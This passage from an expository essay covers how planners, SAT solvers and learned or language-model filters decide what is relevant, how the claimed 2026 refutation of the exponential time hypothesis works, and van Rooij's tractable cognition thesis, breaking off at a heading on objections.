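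In the delivery task, the method removes the 20 other parcels and leaves five facts. Suppose the depot also has a gate, which must be open for the van to leave, and a keypad that opens and closes it. The planner can ignore the keypad if the gate starts open, because no action that moves the van or the parcel closes the gate, but not if the gate starts closed. Kumar and colleagues call such facts conditionally irrelevant. The planner can likewise ignore painting in the task with the white blocks, because the blocks start white and stacking them doesn't change their colour.

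The method's running time grows roughly with the number of facts times the number of actions. This speed does not contradict the PSPACE-completeness theorem, because the method is allowed to keep irrelevant things, as it does when it keeps both of two identical vans.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the game Minecraft with about 10¹³⁵ states. When the task was to make a bed, the method cut the number of states to about 10²⁸ and the total time from 3,450 seconds to 212. For dyeing wool, the total time fell from 168 seconds to 5. But the method removed nothing from a standard set of tasks in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and in one driving task the analysis took more time than it saved. Standard competition tasks contain few irrelevant details, so the researchers added some to most of the tasks they used. An agent that has to be ready for many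 different goals would carry far more irrelevant information than a competition task does.

### Why planners usually succeed anyway

Planners solve most benchmark tasks in seconds, even though planning is PSPACE-complete. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) explains much of this with width, a measure of how many facts a planner must track together.

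They introduced a search procedure called Iterated Width, which explores the states one action away from the start, then those two actions away, and so on. In its first full round, it keeps only states that make some fact true for the first time in the search. If that round ends without reaching the goal, the search restarts and keeps any state with a new pair of facts, then in the next round a new triple, and so on.

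In the delivery task, driving the empty van to the office makes "van at office" true for the first time, so the search keeps that state. It also keeps the state in which parcel 1 is in the van at the depot. If the van then takes the parcel to the office, neither "van at office" nor "parcel 1 in van" is new, so the search discards the state. The round fails because the only way to the goal goes through that state. In the next round the search keeps it, because the two facts have never been true together. Unloading the parcel then completes the plan.

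The width of this task is 2. A task's width is the smallest number w for which there is a chain of sets of facts, each containing at most w facts, that meets two conditions. Any shortest plan for one set can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next, and every shortest plan for the last set is also a shortest plan for the goal. Here the chain is "van at depot", "parcel 1 in van", "parcel 1 in van and van at office", and "parcel 1 at office".

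The 65 facts form only 2,080 pairs, so the second round keeps at most about 2,080 of the 21 billion states. The search avoids going through every combination of the other parcels' locations without ever establishing that those parcels are irrelevant, and it even loads some of them. For a task of width w, the work grows polynomially with the number of facts, n, and the exponent depends on w.

To see how common low width is, Lipovetzky and Geffner split benchmark tasks from 37 domains into 37,921 tasks with one goal each. On average across the domains, the search solved 37 per cent of the tasks with single facts and 51 per cent with pairs. Fewer than 12 per cent needed more than pairs, though there were exceptions such as Barman, where 91 per cent did. These figures may understate the true width, because the search sometimes finds a longer plan in an earlier round. Overall, the search solved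 34,627 tasks, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762.

Most real tasks have several goals, which can raise the width greatly. If all 21 parcels have to reach the office, the width is at least 21, because if a stepping stone leaves out a parcel, a shortest plan for reaching it leaves that parcel behind. Lipovetzky and Geffner therefore run the search until it achieves one more goal, then start again from there. For the parcels, this gives a plan of 83 actions, with a separate trip for each parcel, whereas loading everything first takes 43. The method can also reach a dead end if achieving one goal makes another impossible. Even so, it solved 819 of 1,150 benchmark tasks with their original goals, compared with 789 for a basic planner that estimated the distance to the goal.

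A planner cannot in general find out quickly whether a task has low width. Song, Umboh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Planning Width* that deciding whether the width is at most a given number is PSPACE-complete, and that the problem is still co-NP-complete when the number is fixed in advance. But Iterated Width does not need the width as input. It tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it finishes soon if the width is low.

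It is less clear why so many domains have low width for single goals. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2024) relates low width to the existence of a general strategy that solves every task in the domain with a shortest plan, and whose progress can be represented by a few facts at a time. For delivering one parcel, such a strategy is to fetch the parcel, drive to its destination and unload it, however many other parcels there are.

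### Learning which objects matter

A household robot needs to know about hundreds of objects, but only a few of them matter for boiling potatoes. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, trained a neural network to pick them out. The network represents objects as points joined by their relations, such as one block resting on another, passes information along these connections, and gives each object a score between 0 and 1. The planner first uses only the objects that score at least, say, 0.95, and lowers the threshold if it fails.

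In one example the goal is to put block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. On the first attempt the planner considers only B and D, and the plan fails because A is in the way. The second attempt includes A and succeeds. The irrelevant block C has a score of 0.03 and never enters the plan.

Leaving out the key to a locked door can keep the planner from finding any plan, while leaving out an obstacle can lead it to a plan that would not work. The method therefore checks every plan against the full description of the task before accepting it, which is easy compared with planning. Given enough time, the method finds a plan whenever the underlying planner would, because the threshold eventually falls low enough to include every object. These safeguards cannot catch an obstacle that is missing from the full description.

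To get training data, the researchers took 40 small tasks from each domain. They removed objects one at a time and put back any object the planner failed without. The test tasks were much larger. The table gives average times for successful runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that failed within two minutes.

| Test tasks | Number of objects | Planner alone | With learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
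| Carrying balls between rooms | 200–400 | 24.5 s (0%) | 0.5 s (0%) |
| Operating a lift | 2,200–3,200 | 87.7 s (6%) | 21.6 s (4%) |
| Driving with a risk of flat tyres | 2,601–2,809 | 24.6 s (1%) | 4.4 s (8%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 13–18 | 3.2 s (0%) | 3.4 s (0%) |
| Simulated robot arm among cans | 1,003 | (100%) | 2.1 s (0%) |

The filter cannot help with the Tower of Hanoi because every disc matters. Scoring objects separately also prevents the filter from choosing among identical ones. If a recipe needs three of a dozen identical eggs, all twelve get the same score, so the planner must consider all of them or none.

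Later methods look for better ways to recover missing objects. *Flax*, the system in *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025), also solves a version of the task with looser rules and adds every object in the resulting rough plan. This raised the average success rate by 20.82 per cent over the best earlier method of this type. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that the training still had a weakness, because the network learned from plans for complete tasks, while in use the planner receives only the objects that the network has selected, even when the selection is wrong. They therefore trained the network on plans for the reduced tasks that its own selections produced. In mazes with movable obstacles, this cut the failure rate by 80 per cent and planning time by 57 per cent compared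 with Flax.

They also point out that when a planner runs out of time, it may lack an essential object or have too many objects to get through. Adding objects would help in the first case but make matters worse in the second, so their system tries several repairs in parallel, including going back to a smaller set.

### Language models as filters

The learned filters above need example tasks from each domain, but a language model already has general knowledge about which things go together. *Scalable Task Planning via Large Language Models and Structured World Representations* (2024) used this knowledge to reduce the number of states for robot planners, which allowed a classical planner to solve more problems.

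In *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) had the language model GPT-5 read formal descriptions of planning tasks and delete objects, actions and types of fact that seemed unnecessary. For example, someone cooking tagliatelle alla bolognese needs neither the seafood nor the instructions for roasting. They tried this once on each of 175 large tasks from seven domains.

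Thirty-six of the reduced tasks did not lead to a valid plan. The planner solved 139 tasks with the filter and 161 without it. But ten of the 139 were tasks it could not solve without the filter, so a planner that tried both versions could have solved 171. The mistakes were concentrated in certain domains. All the reduced block-stacking tasks were valid, but only 8 of the 25 tasks in a farming domain were.

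When the filter worked, it often saved a lot of time but made the plans somewhat worse. In a purchasing domain, the average solving time fell from 696 seconds to 28, while the average plan cost rose from 624 to 850. In one air-travel task, GPT-5 correctly removed three people who did not need to go anywhere. It also cut the number of aircraft from 24 to 11 and removed the option of flying faster on more fuel. The planner did not strictly need the extra aircraft or the faster option, but it could have used them to find a lower-cost plan.

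*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar job to GPT-4o, a model that can also interpret images. The model chooses which objects a robot should consider and which it can treat as one, such as a stack on a tray. Ignoring an object means different things in different planners. One of the paper's planners still avoids ignored objects as obstacles but no longer considers moving them. In a pushing task, the robot's controller ignores contacts with them altogether.

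In simulations of the pushing task, the filter made little difference with two to four objects. With seven objects, the unfiltered controller took more than 4,000 seconds on average, while the filtered controller took between about 40 and 135 seconds at every level of clutter. The robot succeeded in 39 of 45 trials with the filter and in 17 of 30 without it.

If an attempt fails, the system reports the failure to GPT-4o and requests a new selection. With a real robot, 80 per cent of trials succeeded within three rounds, with some successes in each round. Liao and colleagues take this to suggest that the first selection sometimes leaves out contacts that matter. In these trials, such omissions were revealed when the robot failed at the task, whereas the planner of Silver and colleagues can check a plan against a full description before anything moves.

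## What the hardness theorems assume and what they leave open

Planners often solve tasks in seconds even when the general problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-complete. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which rest on an unproved conjecture, describe how work grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, and allow for a method that is fast on nearly every input and slow on a few.

### Whether P differs from NP

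If P equals NP, some polynomial-time algorithm decides satisfiability and another decides relevance. The question was still open in early December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P differs from NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

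In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the same blog, gave his own reasons for the belief. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, but he is more impressed by Cook's theorem, which means that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. Other conjectures about running time have no such theorem supporting them, and several were disproved in October 2026. For example, most experts had believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, until an Anthropic model found a method with an exponent of 1.9992. Of four hardness conjectures that Gasarch discusses, only the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximation, turned out to be true.

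These upsets moved expert opinion on P and NP only slightly. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of the conjecture, about circuits that only add and multiply (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The results in the previous sections depend on the conjecture to different degrees. If P equals NP, Eiter and Gottlob's question about hypotheses is easy too, since a fast program could replace the oracle for NP. Planning might still be intractable, because a PSPACE-complete problem is in P only if P equals PSPACE, which would be a much bigger surprise. For planning tasks described with general rules, such as "load any parcel into any van", Kutluhan Erol, Dana Nau and V. S. Subrahmanian showed in 1995, without relying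 on any conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a plan exists.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a conjecture about 3-SAT. This is the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of clauses and each clause joins at most three variables or negated variables with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial algorithms and leaves room for running times between polynomial and exponential.

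OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. The two algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments, which also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

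*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method. Suppose a formula has 100 variables in two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both. A program can count the satisfying assignments for each group separately and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm alters the formula step by step until it does split, then works back to the original formula's count.

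In Dias and Lima's example the clauses are "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both, but the clauses share b, so the formula does not split into independent parts. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, b in the second clause can be replaced by the blend (1 − T)b + Tc. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", so the formula splits into "a or b", with three satisfying assignments, and "c", with one, giving a count of 3 × 1 = 3. For general T the count becomes the straight line 5 − 2T. Its value at T = 1 is 3 and its slope is −2, so its value at T = 0, the original count, must be 5.

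A large formula requires many blends and a more complicated curve. The slopes take a lot of computation, because the formula splits only at the chosen values of T and not near them. The best balance between these demands gives a running time of 2 to the power of C·n·(log log n)²/√(log n), for some constant C. An appendix to OpenAI's paper gives a second method, which represents the formula as a network of small tables and merges them step by step. This lowers the exponent to C·n·(log log n)/√(log n). The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. But it shrinks very slowly. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the second exponent is 0.36n when n is 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.16n when n is 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

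This is far from polynomial, so the result does not make 3-SAT tractable or settle P versus NP. The NP-hardness proofs also remain valid, because each consists of a reduction, and a reduction from satisfiability to relevance is correct no matter how fast satisfiability can be solved.

The speed-up carries over to relevance. To test whether a variable x is relevant to a formula F, we can write a second formula stating that F gives different results with x true and with x false. This second formula is a few times as long as F, and it is satisfiable exactly when x is relevant. Converting it to clauses of three literals adds variables only in proportion to its length, so judging relevance takes slightly less than exponential time in the length of F.

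Many other problems in NP gain nothing from the new algorithm. Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as one example in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), since translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables, which makes the algorithm's running time no longer subexponential in n.

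Researchers had used the exponential time hypothesis to derive hundreds of more precise lower bounds, including many about fixed-parameter tractability. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of these bounds need only a small correction. They rely instead on a weaker conjecture from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for inputs of length L and any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. For example, deciding whether a network of n points can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ required 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0, under the exponential time hypothesis, and it still cannot be done in 2^(n^0.99) steps under the satisfiability hypothesis.

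### At what size the theorems begin to matter

A bound with a hidden constant leaves open how large an input must be before the new algorithm is worth using. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that the version with the best bound tries all the assignments on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever store a formula large enough for the algorithm to do anything but exhaustive search.

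A guaranteed improvement over exhaustive search requires even larger inputs. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that the guarantee begins only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

Anthropic's algorithm is not usable either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compared it with the best known methods instead of exhaustive search. Several improvements reduced the estimated break-even point for general 3-SAT from 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm of the same general design can beat those methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however well it is engineered.

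So a theoretical breakthrough can leave every actual calculation as slow as before. Even a proof that P equals NP might not speed anything up, since, as Fortnow notes, the algorithm could be too slow to use. A polynomial-time method that was faster than existing methods only from 10¹⁰⁰ beliefs upward would not make an agent any better at judging relevance.

A problem that is hard in general can also be solvable at the sizes that arise in practice. Cherniak's imaginary computer could not check 138 beliefs within the age of the universe, but it was using truth tables. If the beliefs fit the form of 3-SAT, a randomised algorithm that Timon Hertli analysed in 2011 needs about 1.308ⁿ steps in the worst case. For 138 variables that is about 10¹⁶ steps, or five months on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Present-day solvers usually take a fraction of a second. Hertli's bound still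 grows exponentially and exceeds 10¹¹⁶ steps for 1,000 variables, but whether a thousand beliefs can be checked in practice depends on the particular beliefs.

### How solvers cope with enormous formulas

Engineers check chip designs and software by turning them into formulas, sometimes with millions of variables, and running a satisfiability solver. MIT's lecture notes *SAT Algorithms* (2020) report that solvers are often very efficient in practice, although some practical inputs still take them exponential time.

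Solvers build on an old method called branching. A simple version in the MIT notes takes a shortest clause, tries each way of making it true, and simplifies the rest of the formula after each choice. Seven of the eight combinations of values make a three-variable clause true, so the method takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.91ⁿ, for a formula with n variables. This is better than 2ⁿ but useless for a million variables.

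Modern solvers gain most of their speed by learning from contradictions. Suppose a group is planning an outing. If Ann and Carl both come, one rule requires the group to take the big car and another requires it to leave that car at home. A solver guesses that Ann comes, makes 20 guesses about the food, then guesses that Carl comes and reaches a contradiction. Plain branching might reach it again for each of the roughly one million combinations of food. A modern solver traces the contradiction to the guesses that caused it, adds the clause "Ann stays at home or Carl does", and returns to the point just after the guess about Ann. The solver has established that the food was irrelevant to this contradiction, but not that it is irrelevant in general.

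This works well only if contradictions have small causes, as they often do in industrial formulas. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described one form of such hidden structure, which they called a backdoor. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given the right values, lets simple, fast steps settle all the others. A formula for a delivery planning task with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12. Twelve variables have 4,096 possible settings, so a solver that knew the backdoor could finish almost at once.

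But the solver is not given the backdoor. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, and finding a smallest backdoor is NP-hard in general. Solvers rely on heuristics, such as branching first on variables that took part in recent contradictions. The solver still needs a way to pick out the variables that matter, and on these formulas such heuristics are usually good enough. Backdoors are only a partial explanation, since no measure of structure yet reliably predicts how long a solver will take.

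Another such measure is treewidth, which is low if a program can repeatedly cut the network of variables into separate pieces by fixing a few of them at a time. If the treewidth is low, even counting the satisfying assignments is fast. Dias and Lima prove that a random formula with more than three clauses per variable almost certainly has a treewidth proportional to its number of variables, so a program can't break it up this way.

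Solvers do badly on random formulas near a critical ratio of clauses to variables, about 4.26 for 3-SAT. With far fewer clauses, almost every formula is satisfiable and easy, and with far more, solvers soon find a contradiction. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* recounts the conjecture that random formulas near the critical ratio are hard to solve. A solver that handles a chip-design formula with a million variables can fail to show that a random formula with several hundred variables is unsatisfiable.

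Solvers also fail on some highly regular formulas, such as the one that encodes Kaplan and Simon's puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes when two corners are missing. The usual formula has a variable for each place where a domino could lie. Standard solvers use a kind of reasoning called resolution, and the length of even the shortest resolution proof that no covering exists grows exponentially with the size of the board. There is a short proof that counts the squares of each colour, but the formula doesn't include colour, so the solver fails for much the same reason as the graduate student who never considered it.

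### Whether everyday relevance is like the easy cases

The theorems do not settle how hard typical inputs are. In 1995 Impagliazzo used the name Heuristica for a possible world in which P differs from NP but every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that we do not live in Heuristica, but most cryptographers assume we don't, because secure codes need problems that are hard on typical inputs.

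Nebel (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that calling exponential problems infeasible makes sense only if the worst case occurs often. He thought it did for most natural problems, but he wrote before solvers could learn from contradictions, and he already had a counterexample. A program that interprets sketch maps has to decide which lines are rivers, roads or shores. This is NP-hard if a river may start on a road. Real rivers don't start on roads, and ruling this out turns the task into satisfiability with two variables per clause. A clause such as "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true. The program only has to follow these implications and check whether any variable implies its own negation and is also implied by it, which takes polynomial time.

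Everyday relevance might be easy for similar reasons. Most things have no effect on most other things, and the effects they do have usually pass through a few intermediate facts. The planning benchmarks give this some support, since Iterated Width solved nearly nine in ten single-goal tasks by tracking at most two facts together. But people designed those benchmarks and may have left out tasks in which many facts interact.

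If Fodor is right that almost any belief can bear on almost any other, depending on what else the agent believes, the network of beliefs may resemble a random formula more than a chip design. In Chow's football example, the result of the game bears on the beer through a chain of only two or three beliefs, and a solver that followed implications would find the chain quickly if the formula contained all of those beliefs. The example would support Fodor's view only if such connections were so numerous that no small set of beliefs separated one topic from another.

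This is partly an empirical question. Researchers could write down a large body of common-sense beliefs and use a solver to decide which of them are relevant to everyday questions, since relevance reduces to satisfiability. They could then double the number of beliefs several times. If the solver's time grew roughly in proportion and the treewidth or the backdoors stayed small, everyday relevance would resemble the industrial formulas. It would be more like the random formulas if a few hundred extra beliefs made the solver too slow to finish.

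The choice of questions could bias the test, because people notice the cases in which they quickly see what is relevant, and those are easy instances. The sample would have to include questions that people get wrong or give up on, such as the chessboard. It would also help to test people on pairs of problems with the same number of facts, where the facts form loosely connected clusters in one problem and are densely connected in the other. If human judgement is good only because everyday problems have a convenient structure, people should do much worse on the densely connected ones.

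Even if the solver did well, the result would not cover the step Kwisthout calls abstraction, because whoever wrote down the common-sense beliefs would already have decided which ones to include. Solvers can ignore most of a very long list of variables and still reach the right answer, but somebody has to supply the list, and the chessboard example shows that it may omit the most important variable.

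## The tractable cognition thesis

Unless P equals NP, no fast method judges relevance correctly in every case, and that includes whatever method people use. The tractable cognition thesis uses results like this to constrain psychological theories. It holds that human minds compute only functions that can be computed with feasible amounts of time and memory. The cognitive psychologist Iris van Rooij developed the thesis in her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003).

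### From finite minds to feasible functions

Van Rooij assumes that thinking is a physical process and that an algorithm could describe it. Each step takes time and the process has limited space, so a mind that has to answer soon can take only so many steps.

She then treats a cognitive capacity as a function from inputs to outputs. She follows the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes from how it computes it. A theory of face recognition, for example, might specify an image as the input and a name as the output, but leave open the steps between them. The function covers a class of inputs, such as every possible image of a face. The inputs and outputs don't have to represent anything, so psychologists who do without mental representations can accept this premise too.

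A hardness theorem covers every algorithm, so it applies even if nobody knows how the brain computes the function. If the function is intractable, any algorithm a brain might run takes too long on some inputs. People therefore cannot compute the function for every input, and a theory that attributes this ability to them needs revising. Applied to Kwisthout's definition, the argument implies that people do not compute relevance in general. At most, they compute a narrower function that gives the same answers in certain cases.

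Psychologists have reacted to hardness results in different ways. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater gave up on logic as a model of everyday reasoning because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Van Rooij considers this too drastic and notes that the probabilistic models they prefer also run into intractability. She recommends narrowing the theory instead. John Tsotsos did this when he found that visual search is NP-complete if it relies on the image alone. He kept his model of vision but added that knowledge of what one is looking for restricts the search. Others keep the intractable function and say that people compute it with heuristics. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) reject this as an explanation in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*.

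The argument depends on how strictly one reads the theory. If a theory claims only that people usually compute the function and get the hard inputs wrong, no worst-case theorem contradicts it. Van Rooij wants theorists to include any restriction on inputs or tolerated error in the function's definition, so that others can analyse the revised function.

### Polynomial time or a small parameter

The thesis needs a definition of "feasible". In 2001 Marcello Frixione proposed the usual one from computer science, which makes cognitive functions a subset of those computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij calls this the P-Cognition thesis. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), she argued that it may be too strict and lead psychologists to discard true theories. Some NP-hard problems can be solved in time that grows exponentially with only one part of the input, and that part may be small in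 real life.

Her main illustration is Vertex Cover, a problem about networks that can be restated in terms of a party. Some pairs of guests quarrel, and the host wants to know whether removing at most k guests would leave no quarrelling pair. This is NP-hard. But at least one guest from each quarrelling pair has to go, so a program can pick a pair, try removing each guest in turn, and repeat with another remaining pair, stopping after k removals. That gives at most 2ᵏ branches and a running time of about 2ᵏ × n for n guests. With 1,000 guests and k = 10, this is about a million steps, whereas there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of the guests.

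A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where f is any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. The class of such problems is called FPT. Whether a problem is tractable in this sense depends on the choice of parameter. The host might instead ask whether there are k guests who all get on with each other. This is the Clique problem, and the exponent of n grows with k in every known general algorithm for it. Finding ten compatible guests at a party of 1,000 may therefore be infeasible, even though choosing ten to remove is easy.

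Clique is W[1]-hard, which means that every problem in the class W[1] translates into it in fixed-parameter time, with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. W[1] is a class of problems with parameters, and its role is similar to that of NP. If a W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, all of W[1] would be. The conjecture that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable, written FPT ≠ W[1], is stronger than P ≠ NP, and *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* explains why the theory needs a stronger assumption. Equivalently, the conjecture states that no fixed-parameter algorithm can decide whether a program that can guess at each step could halt within k steps.

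Van Rooij's FPT-Cognition thesis states that cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. It relaxes the P-Cognition thesis, since every polynomial-time function also qualifies. How small a parameter k must be depends on f(k), the factor by which it multiplies the running time. When k is 20, that factor is about a million if f(k) is 2ᵏ and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ if f(k) is k factorial. The restriction to parameters that are small in practice is essential, because any problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of the whole input. Van Rooij concedes that "small" has no formal definition and that psychologists would have to find out which values occur. This makes the thesis harder to refute, since a theorist whose parameter turns out to be large can look for another.

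Some experimental evidence supports the thesis. *Tractability and the computational mind* (Szymanik and Verbrugge, 2019) surveys work on categorisation, language and social reasoning, and describes several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails but the parameterised version succeeds. In one kind of social reasoning, however, the tasks that people found harder were not those with higher complexity.

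Fixed-parameter tractability is also directly connected to relevance. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a polynomial-time procedure can shrink any instance to an equivalent one, called a kernel, whose size depends only on the parameter. At the party with k = 10, anyone who quarrels with more than ten others must go, since keeping them would mean removing all those others. Anyone who quarrels with nobody can stay and be ignored. Once nobody has more than ten quarrels, ten removals can settle at most 100 of them. If more than 100 quarrels are left, the answer is "no". Otherwise, the remaining problem is small, however many guests there were originally.

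Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that people may have a mechanism of this kind, since they often solve complex problems by reducing them to simpler ones. They also want AI researchers to adopt the FPT-Cognition thesis as a requirement on their models. But the procedure that finds the kernel looks at every guest at least once, and Dennett's robot R2D1 failed because it went through its beliefs in this way. Such a pass counts as fast in complexity theory, yet at 100 steps a second, a figure van Rooij uses for illustration, looking once at each of a million beliefs would take almost three hours. Dennett's demand that a planner ignore most of what it knows is therefore stronger than tractability in either version.

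### Choosing the most coherent beliefs

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) makes precise the old idea that we should accept the beliefs that fit together best. It starts with a set of elements, such as propositions. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together, for example because one explains the other. They have a negative constraint if they conflict, because they contradict each other or compete to explain the same evidence. A positive constraint is satisfied if both elements are accepted or both are rejected, and a negative constraint is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. Each constraint has a weight, and the task is to choose which elements to accept and which to reject so that the total weight of satisfied constraints is as large as possible.

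There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, to divide 100 propositions into accepted and rejected sets. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the coherence problem, which asks for the most coherent division, is NP-hard. Their proof uses MAX CUT, an NP-hard problem that asks for a division of a network's points into two groups with as many lines as possible running between the groups. MAX CUT is the same as the coherence problem when all the constraints are negative and have equal weight.

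The difficulty comes from conflicts between propositions. If all constraints are positive, accepting every proposition satisfies them all. But if three propositions all conflict with one another, two of them must be either both accepted or both rejected, which leaves at least one constraint unsatisfied. A large network can contain many such triangles and longer loops, and the best choice in one depends on the choices in others.

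Van Rooij proved that the coherence problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the number of negative constraints. A simple way to see why is to imagine a program that picks one belief from each conflicting pair and tries every combination of accepting and rejecting the chosen beliefs. For ten conflicts, that means at most ten beliefs and 1,024 combinations. If "Ann took the cake" conflicts with "Ben took the cake", and the program provisionally accepts that Ann took it, the conflict becomes a reason of a certain weight to reject that Ben did. The same happens with every other conflict, so no conflict remains between two undecided beliefs.

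The program can then solve the rest quickly. The problem is like dividing a set of knots joined by strings. Each belief is a knot, and each positive constraint is a string, thicker for a greater weight. The accepted beliefs are tied to one post and the rejected beliefs to another. A reason to accept or reject an undecided belief is a string from its knot to one of the posts. The best division separates the posts by cutting the least total thickness of string. Finding it is the minimum cut problem, which known algorithms solve in about n³ steps. The program does this for each of the 1,024 combinations and keeps the best result.

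The table compares the two methods on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Each division in the exhaustive search counts as one step.

| Beliefs | Conflicts | Trying every division | Fixing one belief per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 40 trillion years | 1 second |
| 100 | 20 | 40 trillion years | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 40 | 40 trillion years | 35 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 10²⁸⁴ years | 17 minutes |
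| 1,000 | 20 | over 10²⁸⁴ years | 12 days |

The restricted method takes 1,000 times as long if there are ten times as many beliefs, or if there are ten more conflicts. Estimates based on the number of conflicts are too high when conflicts share beliefs. If one belief conflicts with 50 others, the method needs only two trials. Ten rival explanations form 45 conflicting pairs, but fixing nine of the explanations is enough. Finding the smallest set of beliefs that includes at least one from each conflict is the same problem the host faced in removing guests.

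Whether this makes coherence feasible for people depends on how many conflicts they must consider at once. Thagard and Verbeurgt estimate that a person has thousands or millions of beliefs. If one belief in a thousand conflicted with another, a person with a million beliefs would have hundreds of conflicts, and 2 to the power of several hundred is too many steps to carry out. The method could still work for a single topic with a handful of rival explanations, but only if the person had already separated that topic from their other beliefs.

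### A parameter for relevance

Judging relevance is similarly tractable when a formula has low treewidth, and so breaks easily into separate pieces. A program can then count the formula's satisfying assignments quickly, and those counts are enough to judge relevance.

The program takes a formula F, written as a list of clauses, and a variable x. Let F₁ be F with x set to true and F₀ be F with x set to false. The program counts the assignments of the other variables that satisfy F₁, those that satisfy F₀, and those that satisfy both. If the three counts are equal, F₁ and F₀ are true in exactly the same cases, so x is irrelevant. Otherwise x is relevant. In the earlier example, (a or b) and (not a or b) and c, setting a to either value leaves "b and c", so all three counts are 1 and a is irrelevant. For c, the counts are 2, 0 and 0, so c is relevant.

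Setting x to a value only shortens or deletes clauses, so none of the three formulas has a higher treewidth than F. Judging relevance is therefore fixed-parameter tractable with treewidth as the parameter. It takes roughly 2ᵗ × n time for n variables and treewidth t. A person whose beliefs formed a network of low treewidth could judge relevance exactly in feasible time. This would fit the FPT-Cognition thesis, but nobody has measured the treewidth of a person's beliefs.

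### Objections to the thesis

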